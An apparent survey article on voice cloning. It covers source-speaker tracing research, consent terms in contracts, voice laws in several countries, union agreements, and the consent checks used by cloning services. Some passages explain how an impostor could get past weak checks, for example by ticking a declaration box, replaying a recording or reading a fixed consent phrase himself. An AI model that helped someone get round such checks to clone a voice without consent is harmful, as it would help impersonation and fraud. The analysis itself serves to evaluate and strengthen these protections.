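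A model could also score well by recognizing a driver's microphone, room or connection, if traces of these survive conversion. According to Prashnani and colleagues, a session was a single video call that typically lasted an hour, and participants joined by laptop or desktop from widely varied settings. Each driver was therefore recorded with a particular setup. Testing people again on another day and device would help rule out this explanation, but Gerstner does not report such a test.

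The two AUCs in Gerstner's paper, 0.91 and 0.98, measure how well genuine speech was separated from synthetic speech. The first comes from online deepfakes of 58 celebrities and politicians, and the second from the 46 video-call speakers. In both tests, unmodified TitaNet compared each clip with genuine recordings of the person. Clones differ slightly from genuine speech, which was enough to separate most of them. This difference is little help in identifying the driver, because Ana → Ana and Ben → Ana have both been through the converter.

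### Tracing the speaker behind a converted voice

Another line of research addresses crimes in which an impostor has used a voice converter and investigators want to know whose speech went into it. Researchers in this field call the person driving the converter the source speaker.

*Identifying Source Speakers for Voice Conversion based Spoofing Attacks* (2022) showed that a speaker model can identify the source speaker of a converted clip if it is trained on converted clips labelled with their source speakers. Gerstner later took a similar approach. According to *Speaker Contrastive Learning for Source Speaker Tracing* (2024), conversion often moves a clip into the part of the embedding space that belongs to the target voice, and training with these labels teaches the network to map it back to the source speaker.

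A model trained this way may work only on the converters in its training data. In *The Database and Benchmark for the Source Speaker Tracing Challenge 2024*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested whether systems could tell if two converted clips had the same source speaker. One model, trained on a single converter, had an equal error rate of 9.0% on that converter and between 35.7% and 50.5% on 15 others, where 50% is no better than guessing. Training on eight converters helped, with error rates between 6.7% and 10.8% on six of them and around 30% on the other two. On eight unfamiliar converters, the rate ranged from 9.5% to 45.4%. Gerstner trained and tested with the same converter, so the six curves are weak evidence about any other.

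The strongest recent results come from *Expose Your Disguise* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). During training, one part of the system learns to recognize the type of converter and another learns to represent the target voice, so that the main part can separate both from the source speaker. The system compares its result with genuine reference clips, normally three per person, and picks the closest match. With 40 possible speakers, guessing would be right 2.5% of the time, and a standard speaker verification model averaged 7.3%.

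| Test | Correct source speaker |
|---|---|
| 40 speakers, seven converters | 91.0% |
| The same, after a mobile phone call | 79.1% |
| 40 speakers, one reference clip each | 79.8% |
| 40 speakers, four of the converters | 95.5% |
| 100 speakers, the same four converters | 81.5% |

The phone-call figure is an average, and accuracy ranged from 61% for one converter to 94% for another. The last two rows show how accuracy falls as the list of candidates grows, and a police database would hold far more than 100 names. The system was trained on English and did notably worse on Chinese. It also can't name a scammer whose voice isn't in the database.

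Checking an authorized clone seems easier, because only the owner has to enrol, but neither Zhang and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested clones driven by their owners. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the source and target are different people, and trained their system to push the two embeddings apart whenever a clip is converted. When Ana drives her own clone (Ana → Ana), that training would push the system away from the right answer. Li and colleagues took their source speakers from audiobooks and their target voices from a separate collection of celebrity speech. Both studies are good evidence that some information about the driver survives conversion, but they don't show that software can confirm that the driver is the owner.

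It is also unclear which features of the source speaker survive voice conversion. Gerstner wants to capture the manner of talking, whereas Zhang and colleagues describe acoustic traces of the source speaker's voice. A better converter could remove those traces and leave the manner intact. *Who is Speaking Actually?* (2023) has the conversion service hide the source speaker's identity in the output, where the service can later recover it. This method does not depend on what survives conversion, but it requires the impostor to use a cooperating service.

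### Clones that do not fit the check

Zhang and colleagues exclude text-to-speech because it has no driver, and Gerstner's driver experiments use only converted speech. A fingerprinting system would still score a text-to-speech clip, but neither study tested what that score would be. The software produces the delivery and may imitate the reference clip. A scammer's clone could therefore pass as self-driven, while Casey Harrell's authorized voice might fail because its rhythm is no longer Harrell's own.

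Translation is one of the uses Gerstner hopes to protect, but the experiments did not include it. If a dubbing service generates a lecturer's translated speech from text, the rhythm and intonation in the new language come from the software. If the service carries over some of the original delivery, there is more to check. Zhang and colleagues did test several languages, but their converters changed only the voice, not the language, so the results provide little evidence about dubbing.

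A voice owner may license someone else to drive the voice, as when a film star lets a studio use another actor to perform in it. A perfect fingerprinting system would show that the star isn't driving, even though the recording is authorized. The studio could enrol the actor as a permitted driver, and Gerstner's method suits this because it groups clips by driver, regardless of the voice. But nobody in these studies tried it, and actors may be hard to enrol, given how much changes of style disrupted voice matching in the test that Kato cites.

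Finally, Ben might study how Ana talks and imitate her while driving her voice. None of the voice studies tested this. The closest evidence is from video. Prashnani and colleagues compared drivers who spoke the same scripted sentences with drivers who spoke different ones, and the AUC was 0.79 with the same sentences and 0.80 with different ones. Sharing a script barely helped an impostor, but the drivers weren't trying to imitate anyone. Chapariniya and colleagues say they did not study attackers who adapt to the system.

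Zhang and colleagues tested attempts to hide the source speaker with a further round of conversion, and their system still named the right person 82% to 89% of the time. This test involved disguise rather than imitation of another speaker. An imitator's success probably depends on what the software has learned to detect. Copying Ana's rhythm and intonation could defeat a system that relies on manner of speaking, but it wouldn't remove acoustic traces of Ben's own voice.

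## What a voice owner consents to

Consent to a synthetic voice has several terms, and a recording is authorized only if it meets all of them. The table shows a hypothetical contract in which an audiobook narrator licenses a clone of her voice to a publisher.

| Term | The narrator's contract | A use outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Who agrees | The narrator signs | A studio that owns her old recordings signs instead |
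| Who may use the clone | The publisher | The publisher's sister company |
| Uses | Twelve named audiobooks | An advertisement for one of the twelve |
| Languages | English and Spanish | A German edition |
| Period | New audio until the end of 2027, sales until the end of 2032 | A new chapter made in 2028 |
| Withdrawal | Three months' notice stops new audio, but finished books stay on sale | A new chapter made after the notice runs out |
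| After death | Her daughter decides about new audio | The publisher finishes the series without asking the daughter |

Older contracts leave many of these rows blank. A narrator who signed in 2010 had no reason to rule out German, because a German edition meant hiring someone who spoke German. Cloning software can now produce German speech in her voice, and the two sides may disagree about whether the old contract allows that.

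The consent period needs two end dates, one for making audio and one for selling it. With only one date, it is unclear whether an audiobook finished in the last month can stay on sale after the period ends.

A promise to let a voice owner withdraw consent can be hard to carry out. If the clone runs only on the publisher's server, the publisher can switch it off, but nobody can recall every copy of a finished audiobook. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a person can withdraw consent to the use of their data at any time, but whatever a company lawfully did before then stays lawful. A company that relies on a contract instead of consent as its legal basis doesn't have to offer this right, so an actor with a two-year licence can't necessarily leave after one year.

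### Recording, training, generating and publishing

A voice owner may give permission for any of four steps without agreeing to the next.

1. Recording: someone captures the person's speech.
2. Training: a developer uses the recordings to adjust a model, either to copy this voice or to improve speech software in general.
3. Generation: software produces sentences that the person never spoke.
4. Publication: someone releases the result to an audience.

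A podcast guest agrees to be recorded and to have the recording published, but not to have a model trained on it or speech generated in their voice. A volunteer in a speech study may agree to training but refuse any output in their own voice. A patient who builds a clone before losing their speech wants the recording, the training and the generated speech, but would strongly object if a company published their conversations.

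A contract that bans only training on a person's recordings might not stop cloning. Cloning once required that training, but systems such as Qwen3-TTS need only a reference clip. A narrator would be safer with a clause that covers output, such as a ban on new speech that listeners would recognize as hers.

A studio often holds the copyright in an actor's sessions, but US copyright in a sound recording covers the recorded sounds and doesn't stop anyone from imitating them. Because of this limit, a federal judge in New York in July 2025 dismissed the claim by Lehrman and Sage, the actors who sued Lovo, that the clones themselves infringed copyright in the recordings. The judge let them proceed with their claims for breach of contract and under New York's civil rights law, which restricts commercial use of a person's voice without written consent.

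### A new product and a third person

Gayanne Potter, a Scottish voice actor, made recordings in 2021 for ReadSpeaker, a company that sells text-to-speech voices. In 2025 she learned that the train operator ScotRail was using Iona, a synthetic voice based on those recordings, for announcements. Potter said she had understood that the recordings were for accessibility and e-learning. ScotRail had obtained the voice from ReadSpeaker and treated the issue as a matter between ReadSpeaker and Potter.

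In the table's terms, the dispute is about which uses and users the contract allowed. Potter had agreed to make recordings for a speech company, and ScotRail could honestly believe that it had bought a valid licence. The announcements were authorized if the contract covered any ReadSpeaker customer, even though Potter did not want them. If the contract covered only accessibility and e-learning, they were unauthorized from the first day, and ScotRail could not have discovered this by listening to the voice.

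The chance soundalike is harder, because even a contract with every row filled in binds only actor A, whose voice the company cloned, and not actor B, whom the clone also resembles. Giving B a veto over every similar voice would let B stop A from working, but relying only on the contract would let a company hire a soundalike on purpose, as Ford's advertisers did with the singer who imitated Bette Midler. The law therefore has to require more than resemblance, such as proof that listeners recognize B or that the company meant to profit from B's fame.

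### The Tokyo ruling on Kenjiro Tsuda's voice

A court in Japan faced this problem in 2026. Kenjiro Tsuda, a voice actor with a well-known deep voice who plays Kento Nanami in the anime *Jujutsu Kaisen*, had sued TikTok's operator in November 2025. He asked for the removal of at least 188 videos about urban legends and the paranormal, posted by an anonymous account with more than 210,000 followers. His lawyers said the narration imitated his voice with AI and that the account earned 500,000 to 750,000 yen (roughly $3,000 to $4,700) a month.

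TikTok's side argued that the narration used a generic male voice. It also pointed out that the uploader claimed to have trained the AI on a friend's voice (Amber V, 2026, *Voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda’s lawsuit over AI voice cloning dismissed*). If that was true, the friend was actor A and Tsuda was actor B.

On 30 September 2026, the Tokyo District Court became the first Japanese court to recognize that publicity rights, which protect the commercial value of a famous person's identity, can cover a voice. "The human voice is symbolic of individual personality, just like one's portrait," said the presiding judge, Aya Takahashi, in a document that the Associated Press quoted in KSL's *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case*. Takahashi added that unauthorized use infringes those rights when there is an obvious intention to exploit the voice's commercial appeal.

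The court still dismissed Tsuda's request because there was nothing left to remove. The uploader had deleted the account in late May, while the case was under way, and TikTok said its servers no longer held the data.

Reports differ on how far the ruling went. The Associated Press's account could suggest that the judge found an infringement in this case. The Japanese games reporter バスタ木工 (2026) writes in *津田健次郎さんが「生成AIによる声を模倣した動画」の削除をTikTok側に求めた訴訟、動画は削除済みとして東京地裁が請求棄却* that there was no confirmed finding on whether these videos infringed Tsuda's rights. The two accounts are compatible if Takahashi stated a general rule without applying it, which would also fit the dismissal.

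Under that rule, the friend's consent might not have protected the uploader, because someone could choose a friend for sounding like Tsuda. The best evidence of such a plan would be something other than the audio. There was some in this case. According to KSL, the account was called "Nanami", the name of Tsuda's character, and viewers often remarked on the likeness.

The ruling does little for people who aren't famous. A voice has this protection when it has the power to attract customers, according to KAI-YOU's *声優 津田健次郎の生成AI訴訟、東京地裁が棄却 一方で「声もパブリシティ権の保護対象」と認める* (2026), a Japanese report on the court's reasoning. A private person whose voice a scammer clones would need another legal basis for a claim.

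Japan has no statute that directly protects voices, but official guidance is in line with the court's ruling. In August 2026 an advisory body to the Justice Ministry concluded that publicity rights cover actors' voices and that companies which develop or supply generative AI may share liability. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports this in *日 '주술회전' 성우, 틱톡 상대로 "목소리도 지적재산권" 첫 판결 받았다*, along with a 2025 survey by a non-profit that defends publicity rights. The survey counted more than 40,000 social media posts that used voices without permission, with 335 million views in total, and estimated the losses at 3 to 4.5 billion yen. Such an estimate depends heavily on how many of those views would otherwise have led to paid work.

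### What the statutes require

In the United States, most protection comes from state law. Many states recognize a right of publicity, which lets people object when someone uses their name, likeness or voice commercially without permission. States are also adding laws written for AI replicas, according to *Is This Real?*, a September 2026 overview by the law firm Wiley.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, gives every individual a property right in their voice. It defines a voice as a sound that is "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether the sound contains the actual voice or a simulation. Anyone who publishes a person's voice is liable if they know the person didn't authorize the use. The Act also covers anyone who distributes a tool whose primary purpose is to produce a person's voice or likeness without authorization. It probably doesn't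 cover general text-to-speech software, because that has many other uses.

Under this definition, an actor B who sounds like actor A doesn't have to show that the company copied B's recordings, only that the sound is readily identifiable as B. A company that honestly believed it was using A's voice could still reply that it didn't know it lacked B's permission. That defence would weaken once B complained.

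California's AB 2602 deals with contracts for personal or professional services. A term that allows a digital replica is unenforceable for new performances from 2025 onward if it meets all three of these conditions:

- it lets the replica do work that the person would otherwise have done in person;
- it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses;
- neither a lawyer nor a union with suitable terms on replicas represented the person in the way the law requires.

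The law voids a replica clause only if all three conditions hold, so a vague clause can survive if a lawyer negotiated it. The law protects an actor who signs away "all uses in all media" without help, but it may not protect one whose careless lawyer accepted the same wording. When a replica clause is void, the rest of the contract stands.

The federal NO FAKES Act would go further by regulating the licence itself. U.S. Congress' *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) defines a digital replica as a new, "highly realistic" computer-generated representation that is "readily identifiable" as a person's voice or visual likeness. Licences would have to be in writing, describe the intended uses specifically and last no more than ten years during the person's life, according to *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)* (2026), a summary by the Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the adult entertainment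 industry. The ten-year limit would protect a young actor who licenses their voice cheaply and later becomes famous.

Under the revised NO FAKES Act, a platform would be liable for hosting an unauthorized replica only if it knew that the person hadn't authorized it. A platform can't tell this from the sound, so the scheme depends on somebody telling it. The sponsors' summary, *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, also lists a counter-notice procedure for people who think a complaint is wrong and a provision that would override future state laws on replicas.

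The bill also defines a "digital fingerprint", an identifier that matches one specific piece of material and effectively nothing else. A fingerprint can find other copies of a file but can't recognize a new sentence in the same cloned voice. It also can't separate licensed copies from unlicensed ones. If an actor complains about an advertisement that kept running in one country after the licence expired there, the advertisement's fingerprint will also match copies in countries where the licence is still valid.

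The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. On 30 September, Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, single-handedly blocked it on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). It had not become law by the start of October.

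Denmark has passed a law that gives people ownership of their face, body and voice, with rights to removal and compensation, according to The News International's *Hollywood stars back UK campaign against AI voice cloning* (2026). "Ownership" is a loose description, at least of the draft that the Danish government published in 2025. That draft amended the Copyright Act to prohibit publishing a realistic digital imitation of a person's appearance or voice without consent, with exceptions for satire and parody. It regulated publication, the last of the four steps, so people could still make a clone without consent if they kept it private.

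| Law | Terms it sets for permission | After death |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | No fixed length or required detail | Ten years, then for as long as the heirs keep using the right commercially |
| California, AB 2602 | Specific uses, or help from a lawyer or union | A separate law gives heirs 70 years |
| US, NO FAKES bill | In writing, specific uses, at most ten years in life | In the 2025 version, ten years with renewals up to 70 |
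| Denmark, 2025 draft | Consent, with no fixed length | 50 years |

Whether a recording's use requires permission can depend on the term in the last column. For an actor who died in 1970, California's 70-year term runs until 2040, while a 50-year term would have ended in 2020. A studio that wants the actor's voice for a new film might need the grandchildren's permission in California but no permission in a place with a 50-year term.

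None of these laws gives a person who has signed a valid licence a general right to revoke it. The ten-year limit in the NO FAKES bill comes closest, because the licensee would have to ask for a new licence when the old one expired.

### Who has to prove consent

A person who complains about a clone usually has to show that they didn't agree to it, which is difficult because there is rarely a document showing that someone never gave permission. A company that did get permission should have a contract. This is why a British campaign seeks to make the company prove it had permission.

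Save Our Voices Now (2026) asks the UK government for a statutory right for everyone to own their voice as intellectual property, a legal burden on AI developers to prove consent, and enforcement in UK courts against any platform with UK users. In August 2026 more than 80 performers, including Nicola Coughlan and Hugh Bonneville, backed an open letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, and the campaign launched a petition. English law has no general right in a voice, so people must rely on rules made for other purposes, such as data protection and false endorsement.

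Moving the burden would have helped in a case like Tsuda's, where the only evidence of the friend was a claim on a website. The uploader would have had to produce the friend, or at least the friend's recordings and agreement. But the campaign places the burden on "the AI developer", and the developer of downloadable software may not know who cloned whom. The Qwen Team can't show consent for a clone that a stranger made at home. The rule would work better against services that make clones on their own servers, because they can ask for evidence first, or against whoever publishes the recording.

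Honest users also face a risk. If resemblance alone can force someone to prove consent, actor A and the company must answer every actor B who thinks the voice sounds like theirs. Courts would still have to decide whose voice it is. Scammers are a separate problem. According to The News International, the campaign cites research in which 28% of UK adults believed a voice-cloning scam had targeted them, but a criminal hiding from the police won't come to court to prove consent.

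### Labels under the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which applies from 2 August 2026, requires disclosure that content is artificial. Two of its duties matter most for recorded voices:

- Providers of systems that generate synthetic audio must mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect it as artificial. The marking has to be effective and robust as far as is technically feasible. EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to give systems already on the market until 2 December.
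- Deployers, meaning those who use a system other than for personal, non-professional activity, must disclose that a deepfake is artificial. In an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, they can do this in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

People who interact directly with an AI system, such as an automated phone agent, must also be told that it is AI, unless this is obvious.

The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The definition doesn't include consent, so a lecturer's authorized dub can count as a deepfake, since viewers may think the lecturer spoke Spanish. The dubbing service's customer would have to disclose it even though everyone involved agreed to the dub.

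An "AI-generated" label identifies how a recording was made, and it remains accurate after a licence expires. A company that labels an unlicensed clone complies with Article 50 but may still owe the voice owner money. Forgetting to label a fully licensed clone breaks Article 50 without wronging the owner. Getting every platform to display these labels reliably is a separate problem, and solving it would not help voice actors find unauthorized copies.

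Tsuda's case shows that disclosing that a voice is AI-generated settles little. The uploader did so openly, and the dispute was about whose voice it was and whether anyone needed Tsuda's permission.

### Performers' union terms

Union contracts contain some of the most detailed consent terms in use. The 2023 film and television agreement of SAG-AFTRA, the main US performers' union, distinguishes two kinds of replica. A producer makes an employment-based replica with the performer's participation, for example by recording them on set. An independently created replica is made from existing material, without the performer taking part.

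Employment-based and independently created replicas both generally require clear and conspicuous consent, with a reasonably specific description of the intended use. When an employment-based replica is used in the film the performer was hired for, the producer pays for the days the performer would have worked. For an independently created replica, the two sides negotiate a price. Consent given in life continues after death unless the performer limited it. If the performer never gave consent, the producer must ask whoever represents the estate, or the union if nobody can be found.

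An exception applies when the result stays substantially as the performer scripted, performed or recorded it. This allows ordinary editing but leaves room for dispute over how much a studio can change before an edit becomes a new performance. Replacement lines like the ones a game company generated for the actor in Sharma and colleagues' study are close to that boundary.

The union's video game agreement, which members ratified in July 2025 after a strike that lasted almost a year, also lets performers suspend their consent to new replica material during a strike. Without that term, a company could generate the missing lines in the strikers' voices. An agreement with Narrativ, an online marketplace for audio advertising, gives performers more control over scope by letting them approve each advertisement and set their own price above a minimum.

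These terms bind the companies that sign them. Lehrman and Sage got their Lovo work through Fiverr, a freelance marketplace where no union contract applied. People with the least bargaining power therefore often have to write their own terms.

### Registers and machine-readable permissions

A platform that wanted to check a clone against its licence would need somewhere to look. Several existing systems cover part of this.

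- California's Secretary of State publishes a register of people who claim to have inherited a dead celebrity's publicity rights. Heirs must register before they can recover damages for a use. The register is in operation, and it tells a film company whom to ask, but not what the heirs have already allowed.
- YouTube has let creators choose since December 2024 whether outside companies may train AI on their videos. The default is no. The channel's owner makes the choice, so a podcast host can answer for a guest.
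- The Creator Assertions Working Group, which writes extensions to the C2PA provenance standard, has a format for stating whether others may use a file for AI training. The statement belongs to one file and doesn't follow the voice into other recordings.
- The Open Digital Rights Language, a web standard from 2018, can express permissions with limits on purpose, recipient, language and date. News organizations use a version of it to license their material. It could describe most of the narrator's contract, but it is only a format, and someone would still have to publish the permissions and keep them up to date.

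The 2025 version of the NO FAKES bill would have added a public directory at the US Copyright Office listing who held a person's rights after death, as California's register does.

None of these systems would let a platform look up whether the narrator had allowed a German edition. The company that made the clone may know. Michael Caine and Matthew McConaughey made deals in 2025 with the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs, according to KSL, and ElevenLabs can check a request for either voice against the contract. A video site that receives the finished recording can't see that contract, and the parties may not want it to, because the contract probably also states the fee.

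## Checking consent before a voice is cloned

Unlike a video site, which receives the finished recording, a company that clones voices can ask for evidence of permission before any synthetic speech exists. Cloning companies can use six main checks, and many combine several. The table ranks them roughly by the strength of the evidence they provide.

| Check | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
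| Ticked box | The customer claims to have permission | Whether the claim is true |
| Recorded statement | A recording contains words of consent | Who spoke them, and when |
| Fresh sentence | Someone produced the words after the service chose them | Who spoke them |
| Live recording | The sound arrived during the session | Whether a person was making it |
| Speaker match | The statement and the audio for cloning sound like one person | Whether both come from a human |
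| Verified identity | A named person took part | Whether that person owns the voice |

Suppose Carl wants to clone the voice of Dora, a podcast host, without asking her. A checkbox declaring that he has consent stops him only if he is unwilling to lie, although the false declaration may count against him later. If the service asks for a spoken consent statement but doesn't compare the speaker's voice with the voice being cloned, Carl can read the statement himself. Comparing the voices prevents this, and requiring a new sentence each time keeps him from reusing a statement Dora recorded for another company. With both checks in place, Carl needs either Dora or something that sounds like her to read the sentence.

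The service could check Carl's identity or Dora's. Carl's passport would help the police identify him, but it wouldn't show that Dora agreed. Dora's passport would establish her name, but the service would still have to connect that name to the voice, for example by filming her as she reads the sentence.

None of these checks shows why the owner spoke. If a hotel threatens to take away a receptionist's shifts unless she lends her voice to its phone system, she may read a fresh sentence live, in her own voice, and show her passport. She would pass every check, but a court might still decide that she did not freely consent.

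A carefully worded consent script gives some protection against deception. Lehrman and Sage, the actors suing Lovo, would have had reason to ask questions if they had been asked to read aloud that a company was about to build a synthetic copy of their voices.

### Microsoft's procedure

Microsoft's personal voice feature clones a speaker from a short clip. The clip can be as short as five seconds with MAI-Voice-2, a speech model that the company described in Microsoft's *MAI-Voice-2 Model Card* (2026). The model card and the instructions that Microsoft gives to developers set out this procedure:

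1. The customer applies for access, and Microsoft decides whether to approve the application.
2. The voice owner records a scripted statement that includes their own name and the name of the company that will use the voice. The customer can upload an existing recording or make one in Microsoft's web portal.
3. The customer enters both names in writing. They must match the names in the recording.
4. Microsoft compares the statement with the voice sample to confirm that they come from the same speaker.
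5. The customer receives a voice profile and can generate speech with it.

The instructions don't explain how Microsoft checks the spoken words, whether by transcribing them automatically or by having an employee listen.

The first step is a check on the customer, so Carl would have to pose as an acceptable business before submitting any audio. The later steps combine a recorded statement with a speaker match, but they don't establish when the owner spoke, because Microsoft accepts uploads and only the names in the script change. If an actor recorded the statement in 2024 and ended the contract in 2025, the recording would sound just as valid in 2026.

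In the script, the owner says they are "aware that recordings of my voice will be used" by the named company. With these words, the owner acknowledges the plan but doesn't quite agree to it. Microsoft's *Are you talking to me?*, an announcement about an earlier cloning service, says customers are required by contract to obtain the voice actor's consent. Of the terms in the narrator's contract, the statement covers who agrees and who may use the clone, but not particular uses, languages or dates.

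### Hugging Face's consent gate

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, proposed a different design in October 2025. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) calls it a voice consent gate and includes working code. The demonstration works as follows:

1. A language model writes two new sentences. One gives consent and names the cloning model, and the other adds a wider range of speech sounds.
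2. The voice owner reads both aloud. Hugging Face recommends accepting sound only from a microphone, with no option to upload a file.
3. Speech recognition software compares the reading with the text.
4. If they agree, the gate opens and the cloning model uses that same recording as its reference clip.

The fourth step makes a speaker match unnecessary, because the software clones the voice in the consent recording. If Carl reads the sentences himself, he gets a clone of his own voice. This is possible only because current models need so little audio that the spoken consent can also serve as the sample.

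The post also describes a variation in which the owner consents to the use of other recordings, such as old interviews. Software then has to confirm that those recordings and the consent come from the same person. Hugging Face lists comparing speaker embeddings as a possible future addition, so the demonstration doesn't do this yet.

It is also hard to trick someone into recording a sentence that makes its purpose clear. In the comments under the post, one developer described suspicious requests from near-strangers for seemingly random voice recordings. Another reader replied that the gate at least makes such a request obvious.

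Hugging Face acknowledges that the gate is "not foolproof", since other text-to-speech software could produce the required sentence.

### Strict checks for some clones

Some services check consent closely for one kind of clone and hardly at all for another. Alania-2, the Turkish system that Saygili and colleagues built, offers both kinds. Its instant clones copy a voice from a clip of 3 to 30 seconds. The user must declare that the speaker consented, and the service stores that declaration with the voice but doesn't check whether it is true.

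A professional clone requires one to five minutes of speech, which the service uses to train a small add-on to the model. The voice owner must be present for the consent check. The service displays a random Turkish sentence, drawn from about three million combinations, and the owner has 15 minutes to read it aloud in a web browser. A speech recognizer checks the words, and the service compares the speaker's voice with the uploaded recordings. Someone who already had recordings of the owner reading 1,000 of these sentences would have the right one about once in 3,000 attempts.

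In a live trial, a reading by the wrong person scored 0.20, well below the required 0.45, and the system rejected it within three seconds. This single trial shows that the check works, but the error rates described earlier are better evidence of how often it fails.

Saygili and colleagues justify the stricter check for professional clones on the grounds that these resemble the real voice more closely. In a test with four speakers, professional clones had an average similarity of 0.77 to genuine recordings, compared with 0.65 for instant clones. But instant clones are more useful to a scammer because they need only a few seconds of someone's speech and no training. Saygili and colleagues acknowledge that the stricter check covers only the clones that are harder to make, and they plan to add live verification to instant clones.

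ElevenLabs makes a similar distinction. *Clone your voice in every language, in minutes* requires at least 30 minutes of audio for a professional clone and less than two minutes for an instant one. Professional clones also require a "Voice Captcha", which confirms that the uploaded audio matches the user's voice. For other clones, the page allows users to copy only their own voice or one they have verified rights to use, but it mentions no equivalent test.

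ElevenLabs' *Voice Cloning*, a set of help pages, says that users can make a professional clone only of their own voice, not of another person's, even with that person's consent. A user who fails every attempt at verification can try again after 24 hours.

Allowing people to clone only their own voices simplifies the consent check, because the account holder and the voice owner must be the same person. But it also excludes people who have permission to clone someone else's voice. A studio with an actor's signed contract can't create the clone itself, and a narrator's daughter can't create one after her mother's death, even if her mother had agreed to it. A patient who has lost their speech and wants a clone made from old home videos can't pass any check that requires reading aloud.

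ElevenLabs also blocks some voices outright. According to Biometric Update, its No-Go Voice technology covers hundreds of public figures. This could stop Carl from cloning a head of state but would not protect Dora. Like any voice matching, it could also block an ordinary person who sounds like someone on the list.

The stricter checks create a privacy problem because comparing two voices means processing biometric data. Alania-2 asks for separate consent to the comparison, keeps the voice embeddings only in memory, and deletes the uploaded recordings seven days after training.

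### What speakers say at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI lets eligible customers clone a voice from a recording of up to 60 seconds. The voice's owner must also record a fixed consent phrase, available in 16 languages. The request fails if the consent recording departs from the script or if its speaker doesn't match the one in the sample. One consent recording can be used for several clones of the same actor's voice.

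For the January 2026 version of *Chirp 3*, Google Cloud asks for a consent recording and a reference clip, each up to ten seconds long. The English consent phrase is the same as OpenAI's except for the company's name, and customers can't substitute their own wording. The instructions don't describe a speaker match, though Google may perform one. For an earlier custom voice product, Google Cloud reviewed each proposed use and chose the sentence that the actor had to record.

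In the shared phrase, the speaker claims to own the voice and consents to OpenAI or Google using it "to create a synthetic voice model". The phrase doesn't name the customer, so an actor who reads it for a games studio consents on record to Google building the model, but not to the studio using it. Microsoft's script is more informative on this point. The shared phrase also covers only the making of the model, not the sentences the model will speak or where anyone will publish them.

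Google's system can use a voice recorded in American English to speak German, Spanish, French or Portuguese. The narrator who licensed only English and Spanish audiobooks could read the consent phrase truthfully, and the publisher could then use the system to make the German edition that her contract rules out.

The services differ in whether the words the owner reads express consent and whether they change each time.

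| Procedure | Do the words mention a synthetic voice? | Are they new each time? | How does the service link the reading to the cloned voice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes, and they name the company using it | No | Speaker match |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Speaker match |
| Google Cloud | Yes | No | No method described |
| Hugging Face | Yes, and they name the model | Yes | Clones the reading itself |
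| Alania-2, professional | No, the sentence is random | Yes | Speaker match |

A fixed consent phrase makes the purpose clear, but someone could reuse an old recording of it. Using a random sentence avoids this problem, but a person could read it thinking they were testing a microphone. Hugging Face avoids both problems by writing a new sentence that also expresses consent, and other services could easily do the same.

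OpenAI also creates voices from written descriptions, without requiring a consent recording. It forbids requests to imitate a named person and warns that the resulting voices may not be unique. An invented voice has no owner who could give consent, but Kato's encoders matched some invented voices to real actors. A consent check can't prevent such matches because nobody knows in advance whom the voice will resemble.

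### The Consumer Reports test and later changes

The US consumer organization Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning services and found that four failed to take basic steps against unauthorized cloning (*Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, March 2025). According to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025), the researchers easily made clones from publicly accessible audio at those four.

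| Service in March 2025 | Consent check | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo | A ticked box or similar declaration | Relied on the customer's word |
| Resemble AI | Audio recorded in real time | Accepted a replayed recording |
| Descript | A specific spoken statement | Another cloning service could fake it |

NBC Miami, which carried an NBC News report on the test, counted five services with safeguards that were easy to bypass. The fifth was Resemble AI, whose chief executive had promised six months earlier that there would be no cloning without permission. In *Our Commitment to Consent*, Ahmed (2024) pointed to speaker verification software that matches the consenting person to the voice data. This check can't detect a replayed recording, because the voice on it belongs to the right person.

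Descript's statement was the hardest to fake, but Claburn reported in The Register that the company asked only for a name and an email address to open an account, as did Speechify, Lovo and PlayHT. In testimony to a Senate subcommittee in May 2025, Consumer Reports described both consent scripts and collecting customers' identities as basic precautions.

The test showed what a researcher could do but didn't measure how many customers had done it. It is also out of date for at least one company. In July 2026 Speechify still relied on the customer's word, according to Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students at UCLA prepared for state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission. The complaint alleges that Speechify displayed a script for the speaker to read but didn't check the words, and then asked the customer to tick a box. The testers cloned a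 private individual and a public figure who had not licensed their voice.

Speechify changed its interface for developers two months later. Under the old rules, a developer supplied the speaker's name and email address as proof of consent. The company switched this off on 23 September 2026, according to Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*. The new process has four steps:

1. The developer's software requests a phrase for a named speaker. The phrase works once and expires quickly.
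2. The speaker reads it aloud.
3. Speechify transcribes the recording and compares it with the phrase.
4. Speechify checks that the reader is the person in the sample, and keeps the recording as evidence of consent.

Speechify normally gives developers 12 months to adapt to a change. It shortened the period this time, saying that cloning a voice without checking that the speaker had agreed was "a safety liability". The guide doesn't mention the complaint, and the timing alone isn't enough to conclude that the complaint led to the change.

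This puts Speechify's developer service several rows ahead of a ticked box in the first table, but the company did not require verification for existing clones. If Carl cloned Dora's voice in August by typing in her name and an email address, that clone still works. Requiring customers to verify old voices within a few months or lose them would have closed this gap, with some inconvenience to honest customers.

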